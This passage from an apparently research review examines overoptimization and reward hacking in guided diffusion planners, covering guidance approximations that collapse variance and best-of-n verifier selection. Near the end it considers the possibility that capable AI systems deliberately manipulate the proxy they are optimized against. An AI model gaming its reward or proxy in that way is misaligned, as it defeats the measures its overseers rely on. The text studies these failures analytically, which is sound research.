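Much of the infeasibility has causes other than Goodhart's law. The documented Maze2D wall crossings occurred without a return gradient. Inexact guidance can also do harm even with a perfect reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show this in *Are we really tilting?* for Gaussian data and a reward equal to the negative squared distance from an optimal point. They analyze a common approximation that estimates the guidance from one sampled clean output. On average, it gives the gradient of the mean reward, as an ideal mean-squared-error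 predictor does.

If the data have variance 1 and α = 2, exact guidance moves the mean 80% of the way to the best point and leaves 20% of the variance. The approximation moves it 128% of the way and leaves less than 2%. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) finds a similar exponential loss of variance under greedy guidance. Dandapanthula and Boffi call the effect reward hacking, although it involves no error in the reward. In their Gaussian example, they can remove it by weakening the guidance by an amount that depends on how uncertain the clean output still is. Their experiments use images and simple distributions, so the size of the effect in planning is unknown.

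*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* would narrow the term further, reserving it for unexpected failures. This would exclude regressional Goodhart, because it is an unavoidable result of using an imperfect measure. On that view, the ordinary winner's bias from choosing among noisy predictions would not count.

The evidence for Goodhart's law is most convincing when predicted return keeps rising with the guidance scale α, achieved return falls, and guiding with the true return instead of the prediction removes that fall. No published experiment on a diffusion planner has shown all three results.

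### What would carry over to larger systems

The rise and fall of the true reward is the part most likely to carry over, since it appears in language models, small simulated worlds and MPPI. Bakshi and Bose note that developers already improve large robot models by sampling many actions and executing the one a learned verifier ranks highest. When they tested this with a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs, it did worse than executing a single noisy action once there were 16 or more candidates. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse.

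A KL divergence that is safe for a diffusion planner would be weak evidence of what is safe for a language model. Gao and colleagues found that their constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict peak scores within one setup. But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

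They also warn that their formulas may fail for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Planning experiments cannot test this, because a guided sampler only follows a gradient. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* argues that the strongest form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment in which it operates, and that tests before deployment can miss such effects. Planning experiments do not test for these effects, because the walls of a benchmark maze do not move in response to the planner.
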